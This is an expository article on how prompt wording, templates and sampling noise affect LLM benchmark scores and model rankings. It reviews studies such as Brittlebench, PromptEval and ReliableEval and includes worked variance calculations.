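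*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts that differed only in the system instruction. Across 25 tasks, chain-of-thought raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 69%, using 197 tokens per question instead of about one.

They then copied hidden states from the written reasoning into the end of the direct prompt, one at a time, and recorded which ones led to the correct answer. For each question, they used these results to calculate a direction and turned the direct prompt's hidden state towards it. Accuracy rose to 85%. That figure can't be fairly compared with chain-of-thought accuracy, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the states, and some of those states may simply have contained the answer.

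Applying the average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%. If chain-of-thought worked mainly by making the task clearer, applying the same shift to every question should have recovered some of the gain. The result fits better with the view that the benefit comes from what the model works out for each question.

Two ways of specifying the same task can use different parts of a model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared written instructions with solved examples. Of the 20 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for each method, they found that only four to seven were the same. They didn't test personas or chain-of-thought, but Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, found that chain-of-thought also changes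 how many neurons are active, with fewer on open-domain tasks and more on closed-domain ones.

Explanations based on paraphrases probably apply best to role-play and list templates that still ask for a single letter, because the correct next token is the same as with the direct template.

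## Separating template effects from item difficulty and sampling noise

Item difficulty, the template and sampling noise all affect whether an answer is correct, and a single score combines them. To separate the three, an evaluator needs to run every item under every template several times and record each result.

### The item part and the prompt part

Here are invented results for four items under four templates, with one run of each combination. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

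| Item | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Template score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | |

The overall average, μ, is 7/16, or 0.4375. When every result is 0 or 1, the variance is μ − μ², which is 0.246 here.

Let a be an item's average over the templates. The variance of these averages measures how much the items differ in difficulty. Within one item, only the template changes, and the variance is a − a². Averaged over the items, the two parts are

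item part = (mean of a²) − μ² = 0.328 − 0.191 = 0.137

prompt part = μ − (mean of a²) = 0.4375 − 0.328 = 0.109.

The between-item and within-item variances sum to the total variance, μ − μ², because the mean of a² cancels when you add them. In this table, 44% of the variance lies within items.

The template scores barely show this. Templates 1 and 2 both score 50%, but the model gets items 1 and 2 right with template 1 and items 1 and 3 right with template 2, so the results differ on half the items. The variance of the four template scores is only 0.012, about a tenth of the prompt part, because averaging over items cancels out the rest.

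The same calculation works for any set of prompts. With the twelve-template design, an evaluator could run it on the three templates within one technique and then on all twelve, to see how much the part due to the prompt grows when the technique also varies.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues used this split to test two commercial and six open-weight models. Most of their changes alter the question's text rather than the template around it, so the prompt part here mainly measures sensitivity to how the item is written. The table shows the average loss in points across six multiple-choice benchmarks from the most harmful change of each kind.

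| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and characters | Typos, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new syntax, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

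The abstract's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, is the effect of quotation marks on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models. Its score fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the quotation marks reduced it to 10.7%, far below chance. The scorer accepted only a letter inside an answer tag, so many of these failures were probably answers the scorer could not parse.

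Changes to words and characters lowered the commercial models' scores the most. Random runs of spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.6% to 72.2%, and typos lowered GPT-5's from 74.0% to 64.7%. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, a much higher error rate than in most people's typing. The estimates are also very uncertain because there are only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from word and character changes runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

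GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 3.7 points with spaces around punctuation, 4.0 with a persona and 4.6 with free rewording, but almost nothing with padding. The first three changes are so different that they wouldn't normally have such similar effects, so some of the loss may come from another difference between the runs.

To check that the changes preserved meaning, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether altered questions still had the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 rejected five of 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes, or 0.2%. In one kind of failure, splitting "greater than" changed the question's logic. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0% of it. If GPT-5 accepted nearly everything in that sample too, the experts must have rejected about 6%, so the true rate of faulty questions is probably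 higher than 0.2%.

Changes that seem harmless on multiple-choice questions may still do harm on other tasks. On HumanEval, changes to words cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run.

A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models on a benchmark in 63% of cases. The 63% includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores, and excludes the commercial models.

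### What the share of variance measures

Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness score as the variance due to prompt changes divided by the total variance, with both summed over the benchmarks. The score was about half for most open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Harsher prompt changes would raise the score, so it is useful only for comparing models tested on the same set of changes.

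The steadier model can also have the higher score. Here are two invented models on 100 items, where an unstable item is one that the model gets right with half of the prompts and wrong with the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95 | 50 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Unstable | 5 | 20 |
| Average accuracy | 97.5% | 60% |
| Total variance | 0.024 | 0.240 |
| Prompt part | 0.0125 | 0.050 |
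| Brittleness score | 51% | 21% |

Model A has a quarter as many unstable items but more than twice the brittleness score, because its items barely vary in difficulty. Evaluators should therefore report the variance due to the prompt as well as its share of the total. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU and GPQA, where the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance. They attribute this to models having reached similar levels on those tests, not to a flaw in the tests.

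### Noise in single runs

With one run per prompt, the prompt part also contains sampling noise. For example, item 2 in the first table has results 1, 0, 1, 0. The model might always succeed under templates 1 and 3 and always fail under templates 2 and 4, or it might have a 50% chance of success under every template, in which case the template has no effect. Ten runs of each template would distinguish these cases, with 10, 0, 10 and 0 successes in the first and about 5 per template in the second.

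Let p be the chance of a correct answer for a given item and template. The full split is

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance of p between templates within an item + average of p(1 − p).

Romanou and colleagues assume that the last term, the noise, is negligible when decoding is close to deterministic, but they can't measure it because they ran each prompt once. They therefore describe their prompt component as an upper bound.

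In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of the Wharton reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's answers vary across repeated runs. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts, at temperature 0. For 17.7% of the questions, GPT-4o answered correctly in most of the 100 runs of an unchanged prompt, but not in all of them. It may have missed some of those questions only once or twice, but even at temperature 0, a single run can't be treated as the model's fixed answer.

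Two of the prompts differed only in their opening words, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy with "Please" was 61 percentage points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another.

These swings almost disappear in the average. The report lists the ten largest differences in each direction. Added together and divided by 198, they change GPT-4o's overall score by only 0.4 points, in favour of "I order". Templates 1 and 2 in the invented table showed the same pattern, with equal scores but different correct items.

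Few of these differences look like chance. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points. The report doesn't correct for having tested 198 questions, but 17 of the 20 listed differences would remain significant after a strict correction. Both calculations assume that the 100 runs are independent, but runs sent to the provider at the same time might share the same conditions. Repeating both prompts on another day would show whether the same questions changed in the same direction.

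The number of correct runs required for a pass also affects the result. Removing the line that specified the answer format did not significantly change the share of questions that the models got right in most runs, but it lowered the share they got right in every run by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

The "Please" and "I order" prompts did about as badly on that strict measure as the prompt without the format line. But *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the study, shows both prompts with the line included. Either the original opening, "What is the correct answer to this question", matters as much as the format line, or the format line was missing from some of the runs.

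### Accessibility profiles

Two models with the same average score can differ in how their correct answers are spread across items and prompt wordings. One might get the same half of the items right under every wording, while the other gets every item right under half of the wordings. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's earlier work on changed answers with measures that distinguish these cases.

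They define the accessibility of a question as the probability that the model answers correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent wordings at random. They keep the template fixed and reword the question, but the definition works equally well for templates, with a from the first table as the accessibility of each item. They then define two scores for k attempts with independently chosen wordings:

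Access@k = the mean of 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Reliable@k = the mean of aᵏ, the chance that every attempt succeeds.

For the four items in the first table, with k = 2:

| Item | a | At least one of two correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.4375 | 0.547 | 0.328 |

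Access@2 is 0.547 and Reliable@2 is 0.328. Their sum, 0.875, is twice the average accuracy, as it always is for k = 2. So if two models have equal average accuracy, the one that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other by the same amount. Reliable@2 is also the mean of a², so the prompt part of the variance is the average accuracy minus Reliable@2.

These formulas allow the same template to be drawn twice. When the two templates must differ, Faghih and colleagues use a corrected estimate, which gives 0.583 and 0.292 for this table. The correction matters most when there are few templates.

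Access@k is more relevant when software can check each answer and try again, and Reliable@k when nobody would notice a mistake. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal average accessibility, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5.

### How many answers depend on the wording

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, without using the models' thinking modes. They generated and filtered the rewordings much as in their earlier study. Each question had at least five wordings, including the original. The table shows the median over models, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

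| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one | Depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

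SimpleQA's low figure isn't a sign of stability. Most models fail most of its questions however they are worded.

Testing more wordings can only increase the share of questions in the last column, because one different result is enough to move a question there. Faulty rewordings and noise can also increase it, which is a particular problem for GSM8K. Human annotators disagreed with the filter on 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs they checked, which could put a faulty version in about 13% of questions with six rewordings. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with identical settings and greedy decoding, the measured accessibility changed for between 5.5% and 11.6% of questions.

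Faulty wordings and noise could therefore explain much of the 19.7% for GSM8K. They are much less likely to explain the 55% for TruthfulQA, where the estimated share of questions with faulty versions is still about 15%. The annotators didn't check MMLU, so its 37% is harder to judge.

The original wording can also be misleading about an individual question. On TruthfulQA, the result for the original wording differed from the result for most wordings on a median of 15.3% of questions. Some questions were answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in most wordings, and others the reverse, so the errors partly cancel in the benchmark score. They would still affect an analysis of individual mistakes.

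### Rewording compared with resampling

To separate wording from noise, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from subsets of SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. They sampled five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right.

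For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for different wordings. These figures give estimates of the noise and prompt terms in the three-part split. If p is the chance of a correct answer, two independent answers to the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer. The disagreement for one wording is therefore twice the noise term, and the disagreement between wordings is twice the sum of the noise and prompt terms. Noise accounts for 6.6/17.2, or 38%, of the variance within questions, and wording accounts for the other 62%.

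A study that ran each wording only once would have attributed all of the variance, including the variance between runs, to the wording. This error should usually be smaller at temperature 0. In the greedy tests, correctness differed between repeated runs of the same wording in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, and between different wordings in up to 16.4%.

The choice also affects success rates measured over several attempts. Five attempts with different wordings produced an Access@5 that was 1.1 to 9.7 points higher than five with the same wording, and a Reliable@5 that was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. Repeating one prompt therefore tends to understate what a model can do when the wording suits it and overstate how reliably it answers when people phrase the question differently.

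Collecting this information doesn't have to require more answers than an ordinary evaluation. Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings of each question on half the questions, which takes as many answers as one full run. They found that this usually estimated average accessibility about as precisely as accuracy. The exception was MATH-500, which had only 106 usable questions.

### Chain-of-thought and trained reasoning

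In tests by Romanou and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but made it only slightly more stable. Typos, missing function words or extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without chain-of-thought (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%).

Both drops are smaller than those in the main results, where the same three changes lowered the model's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. This analysis excluded questions where the software failed to extract an answer. It also pooled all the questions, which probably gave more weight to MMLU, the largest benchmark. Either difference could explain the gap.

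Faghih and colleagues compared accessibility with and without a chain-of-thought prompt for 21 models on TruthfulQA. Average accuracy barely changed, from 44.4% to 45.1%, but accessibility rose for 21% of questions and fell for 20%. They describe this as a redistribution of capability. But noise would also produce roughly equal rises and falls, and they didn't report a rerun of the unchanged TruthfulQA prompts for comparison, so the true redistribution could be much smaller.

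The results for trained reasoning are clearer. The table shows averages over six sizes of Qwen3, with thinking off and then on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% → 54.0% | 13.7% → 23.9% | 69.7% → 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 96.4% → 97.4% |
| MATH-500 | 84.4% → 93.7% | 65.7% → 77.2% | 92.9% → 97.6% |
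| MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| BFCL | 70.6% → 74.9% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 80.9% → 87.5% |

On GSM8K, thinking made 20% of questions more accessible and 7% less accessible. When nothing changed between runs, as many as 5.8% of questions still became less accessible, so most of the losses may be noise, but the gains are too large to be explained by noise.

On MMLU, thinking made 25% of questions more accessible and 32% less accessible. With thinking, the models could answer more questions under at least one wording but far fewer under every wording. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 6.2 points, while the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points. Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points of that share. The share fell at all six model sizes, so noise is an unlikely explanation, although errors in extracting answers from longer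 responses could have contributed.

### Easy questions and repeated success

Current frontier models also do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

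The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in a family was enough, all five scored 100%.

The stricter requirement alone could explain much of the drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right 88.5% of the time. The 85.8% average doesn't imply that the variations are especially difficult for the models. It does show that the models' mistakes are spread over many families, because a few impossible families would have lowered the 100% score too.

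The test can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from wording, because the main score combines variations with repeated runs, and a variation may contain different objects, which can make it a different item with a different answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

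## Model rankings and the number of templates a study needs

People often use benchmark scores to compare models, but the choice of template can decide which model ranks first. The ranking would stay the same if a new template lowered every model's score by the same amount. However, Sclar and colleagues found that a format that works well for one model often doesn't work well for another, and Romanou and colleagues found that single changes to the prompt often reordered the open-weight models they tested.

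### Rankings under different paraphrases

The founding study on this question, by Mizrahi and colleagues, covers 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. The main run used 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, and a smaller run used four OpenAI models. After removing faulty paraphrases, the researchers had about 240 templates for each LMENTRY task and 175 for each BIG-bench Hard task. For BIG-bench Lite, they used the instructions written by Sun's students. They then ranked the models separately under each template.

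Kendall's W measures how well a whole set of rankings agrees. With m templates and K models, let R be the sum of a model's ranks over the templates and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × the sum of (R − R̄)² / (m² (K³ − K)).

W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. Here is an invented example with four templates and three models:

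| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The average sum is 8, so the squared differences from it add up to 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and W is 12 × 18 / (16 × 24), or 0.56. With hundreds of templates, W is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of templates, the measure Hua and colleagues used.

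| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | 0.271 | 0.540 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.628 | 0.873 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.316 | 0.913 |

On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first out of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. This is an extreme case, because the researchers looked for the two templates whose rankings differed most among 175 templates, which form about 15,000 pairs. W is a better measure of how much rankings usually differ between templates.

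Some of the disagreement probably comes from scoring, since Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring can reorder models. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on the BIG-bench tasks and the benchmark's own script on LMENTRY. They suspect that the script has an error for one task. Their BIG-bench Hard templates included an example of the answer format, which may be one reason agreement was higher on those tasks.

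The number of items also affects rankings. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reused these results in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* and reported that some LMENTRY tasks had only 26 items. On a task that small, one changed answer moves a score by almost 4 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

### Different metrics for different users

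Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize results across many templates depends on who will use the summary, and they propose three summaries. The last column shows the results for Falcon-7B on an LMENTRY task about rhyming words, with the combined score calculated from the other two.

| Metric | Calculation | Intended use | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (MaxP) | Score under the best template | Building one application with a fixed template | 0.74 |
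| Average (AvgP) | Mean score over all templates | Reporting how a new model performs | 0.17 |
| Combined (CPS) | MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)) | Choosing a model for many tasks or a chatbot | 0.32 |

The bracketed term in the combined score rewards robustness. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would score 0.57, well above Falcon-7B, which has a higher maximum.

Falcon-7B shared first place on this task by maximum score. Across LMENTRY, models built on LLaMA competed with the T5 models on maximum score but fell behind on average score, because they scored close to zero with many templates. On most tasks, the top three models under the original template differed from the top three by maximum or average score.

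The original templates also tended to overstate the performance of the OpenAI models. With these templates, the models scored above their estimated average across the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the model davinci the advantage averaged 21 points.

The template with the highest score may have come first just by chance. Suppose 240 templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on its own random set of 100 items. The highest of the 240 scores would be about 64% on average. Testing all the templates on the same items reduces this exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the chosen template again on new items.

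### Moving a model up the leaderboard

Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many accept a short instruction with the text. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 model-written instructions for each. They also simulated a leaderboard that combined the rankings from all the datasets.

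With the default instructions, bge-small ranked last of the six models. It ranked first when it got its best instruction for each dataset and the other five got their worst. Each of the other models also ranked first when the instructions were chosen in its favor this way. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe this as an upper limit on manipulation, because nobody who submits a model to a public leaderboard can choose the instructions for the other models. But someone who runs all the models for their own paper or product announcement can choose the instructions for each one.

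In a more realistic test, one model was given its best instructions while the others kept their defaults, which moved bge-large from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and point out that it needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report whichever prompt worked best during development. Most of the models' published scores were above the median score across their 40 or so instructions, but the BGE models' published scores were unusually low on three datasets.

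These results are useful evidence in the dispute over scoring. An embedding model doesn't write an answer, so a scorer can't miss the answer because of its phrasing. The standard deviation was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, but it reached 30% to 45% for the BGE models on some datasets. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

### Whether the best template stays the best

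Reporting each model's best template is practical only if evaluators can identify it. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of GSM8K and MMLU, varying the phrasing, reasoning cues and output rules. They ranked the prompts on five random subsets of each benchmark. The table compares pairs of subsets with 200 items each.

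| Model | GSM8K: rank correlation | GSM8K: same best prompt | MMLU: rank correlation | MMLU: same best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.876 | 20% | 0.595 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.906 | 20% | 0.821 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 30% | 0.862 | 10% |

The prompt rankings agree fairly well across subsets, but the top prompt keeps changing. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each of the five subsets had a different top prompt. Bad prompts are easy to identify, but several good ones have nearly the same accuracy, so which one ranks first depends on a few items. Any of the leading prompts will do for someone who just wants a good one, so the changes matter mainly to someone who tries to reproduce a published "best prompt" or draws conclusions from its wording.

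Du and colleagues write that the rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their results show this only for Qwen2.5-7B. That model's GSM8K accuracy, about 30% with the selected prompts, is surprisingly low. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3% on the same benchmark with no instructions. Token limits or failures to extract the answer may have affected the rankings too.

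As a remedy, Du and colleagues choose the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound. If a prompt has a mean score x̄ and a standard deviation s over c subsets, the bound is

x̄ − z × s / √c,

where z sets the penalty for inconsistency. With z = 1, they chose a prompt on four subsets and tested it on the fifth. In 18 comparisons, this rule did better than choosing the highest mean six times, worse four times, and equally well eight times. The largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2%, came with standard deviations of about 13 points, so the evidence for the rule is weak.

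### Why more items do not solve the problem

Suppose an evaluator draws T templates at random from all the reasonable ones and runs each on the same n items. The variance of the average score is approximately

template variance / T + item variance / n + residual variance / (T × n).

The template variance measures how much some templates are better than others across all items. The item variance measures how much the items differ in difficulty. The residual is the remaining variance, which comes from sampling noise and from templates that help on some items and hurt on others.

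The template variance is divided only by T, the number of templates. If the standard deviation between templates is 4 points, a study with one template has an error of about 8 points either way (two standard deviations), even with a million items. With sixteen templates, the standard deviation of the average falls to 4/√16, or 1 point, and the error falls to about 2 points either way.

The next table adds the other two terms, with standard deviations of 35 points for items and 30 for the residual. These values are invented, but they would suit a model that scores about 70%.

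| Items | Templates | Answers needed | Likely error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±10.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±8.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±5.7 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 | ±5.4 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 32,000 | ±2.6 |

If a study collects 2,000 answers, ten templates on 200 items give a better estimate than one template on 2,000 items. But with only 200 items, going from ten templates to sixteen hardly helps, because most of the remaining error comes from the items.

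An evaluator can reduce the error further by drawing a new template for each item. With 2,000 items and a large pool of templates, the likely error is ±2.1 points for the same 2,000 answers. All three variances are divided by 2,000 because each answer has its own item and its own template. Mizrahi and colleagues used this design to estimate the OpenAI models' averages and repeated it 20 times. However, an evaluator can't use it to tell which templates are good or bad, because each template gets only a handful of items.

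When two models answer the same items, much of the item variance cancels out of the difference between their scores. The template variance cancels only if the same templates suit both models. Suppose template effects are unrelated between the models, each model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across templates, and model A is 5 points better than model B on average. With one template, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, and B comes out ahead about 19% of the time. With sixteen templates, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and B almost never comes out ahead. One template is enough to rank models that are 20 points apart, but ranking models that are 2 points apart may take dozens.

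### How many templates are enough?

In *RELIABLEEVAL*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose T, the number of templates. They call an evaluation reliable if the mean and variance of its template scores are both likely to be close to those for all possible templates. They suggest a margin of 0.01, which is 1 percentage point for the mean, allowing a 10% chance of falling outside it.

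The evaluator first defines a set of prompt variations that preserve the original meaning, such as new instructions or a different order of options. A relatively cheap reference model then answers the benchmark with N = 100 prompts drawn at random from that set. For each smaller number n, the evaluator takes many subsets of n prompts and records how far each subset's average score is from the average over all 100. The recommended number is the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these distances is within the margin. The evaluator then runs every model on that many prompts and reports the distribution of scores.

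Lior and colleagues tested five models on GPQA Diamond, MMLU and SimpleQA, which gives 15 standard deviations. Their median is about 1.7 points, but three lie between 5.6 and 7.1, so the 4 points in the example above is high for most of these models and too low for a few. If the scores are roughly normal, the number of templates for a margin of 1 point, with a 5% risk, is (1.96 × standard deviation)²:

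| Standard deviation between templates | Templates needed |
|---|---|
| 1.7 points | About 11 |
| 4 points | About 61 |
| 7 points | About 188 |

ReliableEval can't recommend 188 templates because it treats the average of 100 prompts as the true value. A subset's average must approach that value as the subset grows to 100 prompts, even if all 100 give a poor estimate. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the procedure would recommend about 65. Using more than 100 prompts would reduce this problem but cost more. The margin of 0.01 also hardly restricts the variance, since none of the 15 variances was above 0.0051.

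The estimated number of prompts also depends on the reference model. In the researchers' tests, Llama-3.1-8B needed more prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the number estimated on the smaller model was high enough for the larger one. But the five main models needed different numbers on the same benchmark, and a model with five times the reference model's variance needs about five times as many prompts.

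The measured variances include more than the effect of templates. For SimpleQA, each prompt was tested on a new random sample of 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 questions. That sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.0 to 1.7 points that four of the five models showed. To measure the effect of templates, an evaluator should use the same questions for every prompt.

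Running the reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, cost $420, and the other four commercial services cost $60 to $100 each, a modest total for a study of this size.

### PromptEval

Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the cost in another way. Their method, PromptEval, starts with a fixed pool of templates and estimates the score of every one after running only a small share of the possible combinations of template and item. It adapts a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students who have answered different questions. Here each template takes the place of a student:

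P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the quality of the template and β the difficulty of the item. A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which combinations to run. PromptEval repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items, so that every template and every item gets about the same number of answers.
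2. Run those combinations and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed results most likely. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.
4. Use the formula to predict the chance of success for every combination that wasn't run. A template's estimated score is the average of its observed results and its predicted chances.
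5. Sort the estimated scores to get their distribution, including the median and the scores of unusually good or bad templates.

Suppose a model answers one of four items correctly with a particular template, for a raw score of 25%. If it answers those same items correctly only 10% of the time with other templates, the items must be hard, and this template is probably better than average. PromptEval makes that correction for all the templates and items at once. Its more advanced versions also estimate θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so results for one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

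On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many model answers as it takes to run two templates in full. The paper's conclusion gives a range of two to four templates over several benchmarks. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, while estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

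The formula assumes that a better template is better on every item. A template that helps with calculations but hurts on history questions breaks this assumption. Such effects may largely cancel in an overall score, but they make PromptEval's predictions for individual items much less trustworthy. The evaluator still has to choose the pool, and precise estimates for 100 poorly chosen templates aren't very useful. The saving also shrinks with a smaller pool. With only 20 templates on MMLU, PromptEval still did better than averaging each template's few results, but by less.

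To test the method, the researchers also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall MMLU score under every template. The templates differed mainly in details such as separators, but the result still shows that a ranking from one template can be informative when one model is clearly ahead.

Within single subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged about 10 points. Much of that gap may come from the small number of questions, which averages about 250 per subject. With that many questions, a residual of 30 points adds a standard deviation of 1.9 points to each template's score, so the best and worst of 100 templates would be about 9.5 points apart even if all the templates were equally good. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of templates and questions.

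Maia Polo and colleagues also compared four models of similar ability using 100 different prompts for an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The models' ranking changed under 36 of the 100 judge prompts, although the prompts given to the four models stayed the same.

### The case for a single fixed template

Testing with a single template takes less compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 templates in full takes 1.4 million answers per model. A single template also lets a developer compare a new model with published scores without rerunning the older models. When the benchmark's designers fix the template, developers can't choose one that favors their own model, which is the freedom Kostiuk and Enevoldsen warn about.

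Cost is the weakest of these arguments, because drawing a random template for each item costs no more than a normal run. The other two are better, but they support a shared standard, which need not be a single template. A benchmark could publish 20 templates and require everyone to use all of them, or assign one to each item in advance. That would keep results comparable and reduce the chance that the standard happens to suit one model, though it would still leave out templates the designers didn't think of.

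Testing models with one shared template shows how they compare under that template. This may be all a developer needs to track progress between two versions of the same model, as long as the new version's gain doesn't come only from handling that wording better.

### The case for each model's best prompt

Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all has good reason to look for its best prompt. If the model succeeds with a clear template and fails with a vague one, the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. A company building one product also has little use for an average over many prompts, because it will use only the one that works best.

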